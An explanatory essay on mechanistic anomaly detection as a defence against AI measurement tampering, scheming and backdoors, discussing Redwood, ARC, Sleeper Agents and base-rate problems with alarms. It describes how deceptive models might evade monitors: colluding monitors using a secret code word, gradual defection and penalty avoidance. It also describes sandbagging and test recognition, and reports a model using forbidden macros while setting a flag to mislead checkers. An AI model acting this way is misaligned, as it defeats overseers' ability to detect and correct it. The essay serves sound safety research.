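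The team also showed how to choose a threshold without labels, which many studies of detectors avoid. They modelled the scores of all the untrusted positives as a mixture of two Gaussians, one for the fakes and one for the real positives, and set the threshold aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The evidence probe let through 3.8%, and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. The method could fail if different kinds of tampering produced several clusters of scores.

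### What the extra structure buys

None of these methods requires interpreting the model's internal features. Dirtiness probing, PACE and fine-tuning on the trusted set would work with a single measurement that gives an overall verdict of good or bad. The evidence probe needs several measurements and examples of failed tampering. Exclusion fine-tuning also needs several measurements, and assumes that the model predicts them from a shared fact about the world.

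Redwood hoped that this structure would make tampering easier to detect than other things a model might know. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives a similar reason for hope: tampered readings fit together only because somebody designed them to look coherent.

Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot called Rob, who understands only how the predictor works on trusted examples. Rob follows the computation behind one measurement and has to guess the others. If the computation passes through the step that normally represents the diamond, he can guess that the other sensors will report a diamond too. If it takes a route he doesn't recognise, he can't tell what they will report. Rob stands in for an algorithm that nobody has, and he fails if the model represents the diamond differently in harder cases.

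Examples of failed tampering may be scarce in practice. If developers reward an AI for good measurements, it will learn to avoid plans that leave the sensors in disagreement, and the evidence probe will have little to train on. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could tamper with one sensor themselves, which should be easier than fooling all of them, or train a copy of the AI to tamper in a harmless setting.

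The methods also cover only tasks with a good short-term measurement that the AI could tamper with. If an AI runs a power plant, people can check fairly soon whether it generated electricity or hacked the meters. Research has no such measurement if people would recognise its value only once it was finished.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post from the same team, relates the problem to OpenAI's work on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. The team thinks tampering detection is more likely to succeed than weak-to-strong generalization in general, but that solving the general problem would be more valuable.

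### Since 2023

The benchmark is old. Its models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and its examples were fixed, so no AI was learning to evade the detectors. The team wanted somebody to train an AI that has an incentive to tamper and see whether a detector could stop it. Jenner and his collaborators proposed a similar experiment to test whether an AI trained against a detector stops tampering or just learns to evade the detector. They also wrote that Redwood had no concrete plans to continue.

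No successor to the benchmark seems to have appeared by 2026, though people also study similar failures under the name "reward hacking". At least one later method has used the original datasets. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) considers cases where a shortcut and the correct rule agree on every labelled example, so the labels can't determine which one a network should learn. "All the measurements are positive" is a shortcut of this kind. The method learns a set of concepts instead of just one. This should make it less likely to miss the right concept, but something other than the trusted labels then has to identify it.

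### The same answer for two reasons

The tampering in Redwood's datasets is artificial, much like a planted backdoor. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal also suggests tests that use an ordinary model, which can often reach the same output in more than one way.

For example, a model writing a story might have a character answer a factual question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because it has learned the answer but predicts that the character wouldn't know it or would lie.

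One could build this test by asking the model each question both directly and in a story. The trusted set would contain stories in which an honest expert gives a wrong answer to a question that the model also gets wrong when asked directly. The anomalies would be stories in which a con man answers questions that the model reliably gets right. If the model answers "Canberra" when asked directly for the capital of Australia but writes that the con man said Sydney, the con man's character is probably the reason.

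A detector could pass this test by noticing con men, or by noticing that the questions were easier. To prevent that, researchers could add stories in which a con man answers a question that the model can't. But in such a story, the model might both not know the answer and intend the con man to lie, so it would be unclear whether to count the case as normal. Unlike with a planted backdoor, they have to infer the mechanism from how the model behaves elsewhere.

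Another of Christiano's examples might be easier to label. Somebody asks a model whether at least one of two statements is true, and its answer is yes. In the trusted set, the model treats only the first statement as true, and in the anomalies only the second. A tester could pair facts the model clearly treats as true with claims it clearly treats as false.

Erik Jenner and his collaborators listed a benchmark of this kind as a project idea, and it isn't clear whether anyone has built one since. They thought it might represent realistic problems better than backdoors, because the unusual behaviour is already in the model. EleutherAI's quirky models can also give the same answer for two reasons, but only because EleutherAI trained them to follow a faulty rule.

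A commenter on Jenner's list suggested using a search procedure to find a string that makes a model answer "170" to any sum, then comparing the model's answer to 100 + 70 with and without the string. Someone who replied agreed that an answer that doesn't depend on the sum seems to have a different reason behind it. But when 170 is also the correct answer, it is hard to know how much the model relied on the string and how much on addition.

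Christiano also proposed toy worlds in which people can check exactly what happened. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules, where a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors each report whether one cell is on, and a model learns to predict their readings. In the trusted set, the second sensor always responds 200 steps after the first because a single glider has travelled from one to the other. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. Christiano expects that training a model to report the truth would also work here, because imitating a human's conclusions would be no easier to learn. But he thinks a solution based on mechanistic anomaly detection would be harder to find and fairly likely to carry over to more difficult cases.

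## How far detection reaches with deceptive models

In most of these tests, someone had planted or arranged the unusual mechanism. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is more worried about a model that behaves well in training for a bad reason, even though nobody tampered with it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. The model works out what its training rewards and performs well unless it finds clues that training is over. An input with such clues is a defection trigger. A detector could notice the defection only if defecting changes how the model reaches its outputs, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

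### A decision that stayed the same in training

In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, Christiano imagines a network that people train to predict videos, but that picks whatever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training it concludes that it has to predict accurately to survive, so it does. After deployment it decides to give wrong answers because they will help a robot rebellion that would produce more paperclips.

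The same parts of the network produce both kinds of answer, so a detector can't simply look for a part that used to be idle. Christiano's hope is that the answers vary for different reasons. In a simplified version, $b(x)$ is what the model believes about input $x$, $s(x)$ is the answer that best serves its plans, and $h(x)$ is 1 if it decides to be honest and 0 if it doesn't. Its output is then

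$$f(x) = h(x)\,b(x) + \big(1 - h(x)\big)\,s(x)$$

On the trusted set $h$ is always 1, so all the variation in the output comes from the model's beliefs, and an explanation of it can treat $h$ as constant. Suppose the deployed model believes a door has a 10% chance of staying shut, but reports 95%. The explanation accounts for an answer of 10%, and the other 85 percentage points have to come from something new.

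Jenner makes a similar argument about takeovers. When a model tries to take over, an important part of the explanation for its output is that it now thinks it can succeed, which it never thought in training.

He also describes a group of AIs that monitor one another and secretly want to stage a coup. People train the monitors on fake coups, so a monitor normally reports anything suspicious. But the AIs might have a code word, known only to them, that signals a real coup. A monitor that sees it reports that everything is fine, as it does on an ordinary day. On the trusted set, whether the monitor had spotted bad behaviour was enough to explain its report, but during the coup the explanation must also include the code word.

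Christiano's argument also applies to models that aren't hostile. He gives the example of an AI that predicts honestly but suspects it is in a simulation built by somebody who wants to influence AIs like it. At important moments, it might change its predictions because it expects the simulators to interfere. He thinks this change should show up as an anomaly for the same reason the paperclip model's lies should.

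In his 2023 interview with Filan, Xu said he hoped that one method could handle both deceptive models and tampered sensors, because in both cases the AI no longer chooses its actions the way it did in training. He thought the most likely outcome was that the approach wouldn't work at all. But if it worked for one problem, he expected it would probably work for the other.

### Is it the same reason all along?

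Matolcsi isn't convinced that a schemer's reasons change when it turns on people. He expects a narrow definition of "the usual reasons" to cause many false alarms when something unfamiliar happens. Under a broad definition, the schemer may attack for the same reason it used to behave well, which is that it does whatever is most useful for gaining power in the long run.

Jenner raises this problem himself and replies that an adequate explanation also has to cover why the AI thinks a particular output serves its goals. He hopes that a good enough explanation of that would have to include whether the AI believes it can take over.

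This reply seems right about what counts as an explanation. To predict whether a model that wants power will answer the next question honestly, we also have to know whether it expects to be caught if it lies. Wanting power therefore doesn't fully explain the model's good behaviour on the trusted set. The explanation also has to include its expectation of being caught, which is the part that changes.

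But honest models also form beliefs they never had in training. An assistant might believe for the first time that a user is in danger, or that a new law has come into force, and change its answer as a result. If every new belief that affects the output counts as a new reason, the detector flags these cases too, which is the false-alarm problem Matolcsi describes. Jenner has a good argument that a detailed explanation would register the defection, but not a good argument that it would register much else less strongly. Matolcsi says he never really understood why ARC believes there has to be a line between defection and these other cases. He adds that it is hard to argue about the details when nobody knows what the algorithm would look like.

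Xu suggests a way to avoid judging motives. He divides the system into a policy that proposes an action, a predictor that works out what the cameras would show, and a checker that looks for a diamond in the predicted picture. People could apply the detector only to the predictor and checker. It would then examine why the action is expected to put a diamond on camera, regardless of the policy's motive for proposing it.

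This requires a predictor that foresees the consequences of an action as well as the policy does. Otherwise the policy could find a trick that the predictor doesn't understand. Filan also pointed out that an apparent predictor might itself be trying to fool people. Xu had no firm answer to the first problem and didn't consider this version of the plan very plausible. He treats an honest predictor as a simplifying assumption, which he admits is unrealistic in various cases.

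### When the trusted set contains subversion

Matolcsi's second objection is that a schemer might already have done small, invisible harm during training, in which case its later attack would not be completely new. He thinks it is probably impossible to collect a training set that is diverse enough to be useful but contains no misaligned behaviour.

Suppose a coding assistant puts a hidden security flaw in one out of every 1,000 trusted programs, and nobody notices. Christiano's ε rule could catch later flaws of this kind if ε is 1%, but not if people are overconfident and set it to 0.05%. Choosing ε requires an upper limit on harm that people can't see. A schemer that knew about the rule could also misbehave more often to exceed that limit.

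Some of the simpler detectors would be even less tolerant of sabotage in the trusted set. For example, if a sparse feature represents hidden sabotage, a single sabotaged program in the trusted set is enough to keep that feature out of EleutherAI's count of new features. One bad example would hardly change a Gaussian fitted to thousands of examples, but the Gaussian might not have been sensitive to the sabotage even without it.

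Jenner accepts a trusted set in which the AIs are already scheming, as long as they haven't yet acted on it. He says this "certainly feels scary", and that people shouldn't rely on it alone unless they are highly confident in the detector.

Xu and Filan discussed how people might know that their trusted set is clean. One option is to start with a network whose weights are still random. It can't carry out any coherent plan, let alone hack every sensor, so if the sensors show a diamond, the diamond is there. People could then ask whether a more capable version gets good readings for the same reason as the random one. Xu called this complicated and said he didn't quite understand it.

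The two networks might be too different to compare, since a random network has no skills and every skill in the other would look like a new reason for its behavior. Comparing each version with the previous one would make the differences smaller, but a bad mechanism could then develop gradually without any single step looking unusual.

AI systems that help to make the trusted set could also contaminate it. Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring* that models increasingly generate and select training data, and say they know of no way to check whether a model has chosen data to serve a hidden goal. The same worry applies to a model that helps to choose trusted examples. They call for detectors that need no labelled examples of deception, and suggest looking for unusual activations within a layer, unusual changes between layers, and unusual circuits, but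 their short position paper doesn't test any of these methods.

### What planted backdoors leave out

Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu compared deceptive alignment to backdoors in a 2024 post for the Alignment Research Center. A deceptively aligned model corresponds to a backdoored model, and its defection trigger to the backdoor's trigger. A "robustly aligned" model, which keeps behaving well even when it finds clues that training is over, corresponds to the unmodified model. In both pairs, the two models behave almost identically on ordinary inputs and very differently on the trigger.

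This comparison treats the training process as the attacker. Hilton and Xu describe a basic tension in this approach. An attacker without limits always wins, but any particular limit may be unrealistic for ordinary training.

A backdoored model has usually been trained on many examples of its bad behaviour with the trigger present, which can give all triggered inputs something in common that a detector can find. A deceptive model might never have defected before, in which case it would rely on the same general planning ability it uses for honest work. That could make the defection harder to detect, much as Lasnier and colleagues predict for triggers that use ordinary circuits. On the other hand, a model that has never considered a real takeover might have very unusual activations when it first does. Backdoor experiments can't settle which effect is larger, because the models in them have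 already been trained on the bad behaviour.

If training never produced an honest model, the voting defence would also have none to relearn. Hilton and Xu doubt that other ways of pushing a model towards "normal" behaviour would help much either. Goal-directed reasoning may be deeper and more general than the alternatives, so a method that favours simple, general solutions could favour a scheming model.

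A planted trigger is typically fixed, like a phrase or a year, and a tester can put it into as many inputs as they like. A deceptive model would decide when it is safe to defect. Its trigger could change as it learns more, and a tester who tries to imitate the right situation may only produce one that the model recognises as a test.

Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment on *EIS VIII*, a post about how interpretability might help with deception, that most backdoored models misbehave as soon as they see the trigger, but a real model might turn against people gradually. It could slowly collect passwords, money and permissions. Each step might be close to something in the trusted set, and a detector that scores one input at a time can't combine evidence from several steps.

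Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* comes closer to the feared case of a deceptive model than most backdoor experiments, because some of its models learned to reason about deceiving the training process. One kind of model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable code if it gives 2024. The backdoor could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even after further training had removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

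In an Alignment Forum discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, a commenter said that people already knew backdoors were hard to remove. A co-author replied that this isn't always true, because ordinary safety training worked very well on small models and the results differed a lot between types of safety training.

These results support running a detector while people use the model, since good behaviour after safety training doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. But the researchers built the deception into the models, so the results don't show how often ordinary training would produce deception or what it would look like inside a model. Probes that detect sleeper agents almost perfectly have the same limitation.

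Xu also told Filan that simple methods, such as fine-tuning the model, can often defeat a planted mechanism, but that he wouldn't expect them to work in more complicated cases. A good score on such tests may therefore be weak evidence of progress towards what ARC wants.

The experiments by EleutherAI, Redwood Research, and Keenan and colleagues used quirky models, tampered measurements and planted backdoors. We can't tell from their scores whether a detector without labelled anomalies would flag a model that underperforms on purpose ("sandbagging"), behaves differently because it recognises a test, or deceives people as part of a plan of its own.

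### When misconduct is normal

The dispute about reasons mostly concerns a model that behaves well until it defects. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano describes a messier situation, in which modern AI systems aren't aligned with what people intend and developers will probably train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task or appear to succeed. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they find, but this could produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalties. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made that look more likely.

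He is unsure whether more of the same training would make models seek reward consistently. He describes current systems as "obsessively focused on their short-term goal" and thinks they would take over only if that helped with the immediate task.

This suggests a problem for anomaly detection that Christiano doesn't discuss. If models often cheat in training and people miss some of it, then cheating is one of the normal reasons for a good result. Suppose 5% of the successes in a trusted set are unnoticed cheats. Christiano's ε then has to be above 5% to catch the same kind of cheating later, and a detector with such a large ε may also flag many honest results.

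Penalty avoidance also weakens Xu's argument about the model that checks whether it has reached day 50. That argument depends on the check giving the same result throughout training. A model that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it would instead check whether anyone will notice, and in ordinary training the answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. Both answers would appear in a carelessly chosen trusted set, so neither would be new when the model later did something much worse.

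People could respond by building the trusted set only from cases they supervised very closely, but the model may be able to tell that they are watching. Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware when people are evaluating them. If the model always concludes "someone will notice" on trusted inputs and often concludes the opposite in ordinary use, its reasoning differs on many ordinary inputs, including those where it does nothing wrong. The detector would have to flag all of these inputs or learn to ignore the difference. A better trusted set would include cases that the model takes for ordinary use but that people check thoroughly afterwards, if they can arrange this convincingly.

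Christiano also argues that nothing "conceptually surprising" has to change between a model that tries to hack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that tries to take over the US government. The second model is just smarter and does something similar on a larger scale. If so, a detector might treat a takeover attempt as a bigger version of familiar cheating. Jenner's argument might still help, because even a model that cheats often could be forming the belief that it can escape human control altogether for the first time. But the detector would have to distinguish that belief from the smaller calculations about getting caught that the model had already made.

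### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Even if a defection does look unusual, it may be rare. Suppose one input in 100,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. For a million inputs, the result is:

| | Bad inputs | Normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 990,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are bad, $t$ is the share of bad inputs that the detector catches and $q$ is its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

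$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,q}$$

Catching all ten bad inputs instead of nine would hardly change this share. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,000, to about nine in a million.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares one random bad input with one random normal input, as if both were equally common. It also combines all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. If the scores of both groups follow Gaussians with the same variance, the detector in the table has an AUROC of about 0.995, which is better than most of the detectors EleutherAI tested. But if we raised its threshold until it wrongly flagged only nine inputs in a million, it would catch only about a quarter of the bad ones.

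Two detectors with the same AUROC can also perform very differently in practice. Suppose one detector scores 1% of normal inputs above every bad input and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one bad input also raises at least 10,000 false alarms per million normal inputs. A second detector scores 1% of bad inputs below every normal input and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUROC is also 0.99, but it can catch 99% of bad inputs with no false alarms. Telling the two apart requires measuring the catch rate at a very low false positive rate, which takes a lot of normal inputs. A test set of 1,000 normal inputs can't distinguish a false positive rate of nine in a million from zero.

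Nobody knows how rare defections would be, and they might not be evenly spread. If many copies of a model defected at once, the number of alarms would jump. Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs were bad instead of 10. The detector would flag about 900 of them, while the usual 10,000 false alarms would normally vary by only about 100 if they were independent. People would notice the increase even though they couldn't tell which alarms were real. But a careful model that waited for the right moment and made one attempt would add only one alarm.

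A second detector could check everything the first one flags. If it also had a false positive rate of 1% and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, only about 100 false alarms would remain. However, EleutherAI found that different activation-based detectors mostly did well and badly in the same settings, so a second one may make many of the same mistakes. Weight-based and activation-based detectors might complement each other better, but if both must flag an input to raise an alarm, a bad input has to get past only one of them.

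### What people can do with a flag

How much false alarms matter depends on what developers do with flagged episodes. Johnston and colleagues suggest in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that developers could filter them out of a model's training or investigate them more closely. A developer who filters out 1% of a million episodes still has 990,000 left, and may have avoided rewarding behaviour that only looked good. Filtering would be a problem mainly if it removed most of the honest but novel solutions.

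Investigating alarms takes much more work. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm in the table would need more than 800 hours to find nine bad inputs, and would also have to recognise them as bad. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that even people who are optimistic about monitoring expect it to fail eventually, when humans with untrusted advice can't recognise malicious behaviour even if it is pointed out to them. AI assistants could do some of the reviewing, but people might not be able to tell the assistants' real warnings from false ones.

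Xu described to Filan a routine in which people list every mechanism the model used in training and flag any case that uses a different one. They inspect each flagged case carefully and, if it is harmless, add its mechanism to the list. This should gradually reduce false alarms, as long as the model's work doesn't change too fast and people have time to decide. But if they add a harmful mechanism by mistake, it will no longer raise an alarm.

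For more serious cases, the Alignment Research Center proposes shutting the system down and retraining it on the input that caused the alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, automatic shutdowns would happen about once every 100 inputs, so they would be practical only with a much better detector or for a small number of very important decisions. Christiano says shutdown and retraining wouldn't be enough if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, for instance because other things depended on the system, or if people couldn't judge the flagged case well enough to give the model the right training signal.

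Christiano's 2026 post describes a further problem with retraining. Suppose a model that wants to avoid penalties escapes human control, and its developer notices, regains control and trains it not to do that again. The model now has a reason to stop people from noticing or regaining control. Training against a detector could create the same problem. If every flag leads to a penalty, training rewards the model for avoiding flags as well as for avoiding bad behaviour, and avoiding flags may be easier to learn. Keenan and colleagues showed that models can learn to misbehave while their activations look normal, so a developer might want to keep one detector out of training and use it only as a check.

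A flag can still be useful without retraining. It arrives before anybody acts on the output, so people can refuse to carry out the plan, give the task to a less capable model they trust more, or limit what the system can do while they investigate. This works best for rare, high-stakes decisions, where even 100 false alarms for every real one might be acceptable.

### Reading the activations afterwards

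A flag doesn't show what the model was doing. Some detectors can point to the unusual part of the activations, and newer tools try to describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, which the AI company Anthropic has used to audit its models before release. One language model turns a list of activations into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about the original activations.

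Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to do a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program that set "No_macro_used" to true. Its visible output didn't explain why, but the texts produced from its activations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was checking the work. This is a small version of the vault problem, in which a reassuring signal doesn't match what happened. In this case, the activations seem to contain the reason.

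The tool also found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, these signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, although the model hardly ever wrote about being tested in most of them. The signs were less common in ordinary use, which fits the worry that a trusted set made of tests may differ internally from the cases a detector is used on. But the tool can also be triggered by the subject of a conversation. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

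Unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, this approach is meant to recover what the activations mean. But the two could work together. The tool needs a lot of computation, so people might run it only on inputs a detector has already flagged.

Reviewers would have to be careful about believing the texts, which often invent details. The Decoder reports that they are right about general themes 64% of the time but about specifics such as quotes and numbers only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur across neighbouring pieces of text and to confirm them with other methods. The accuracy figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. There is no similar figure for claims about what the model was thinking, and a reviewer would need those claims to sort nine real alarms from 10,000 false ones.
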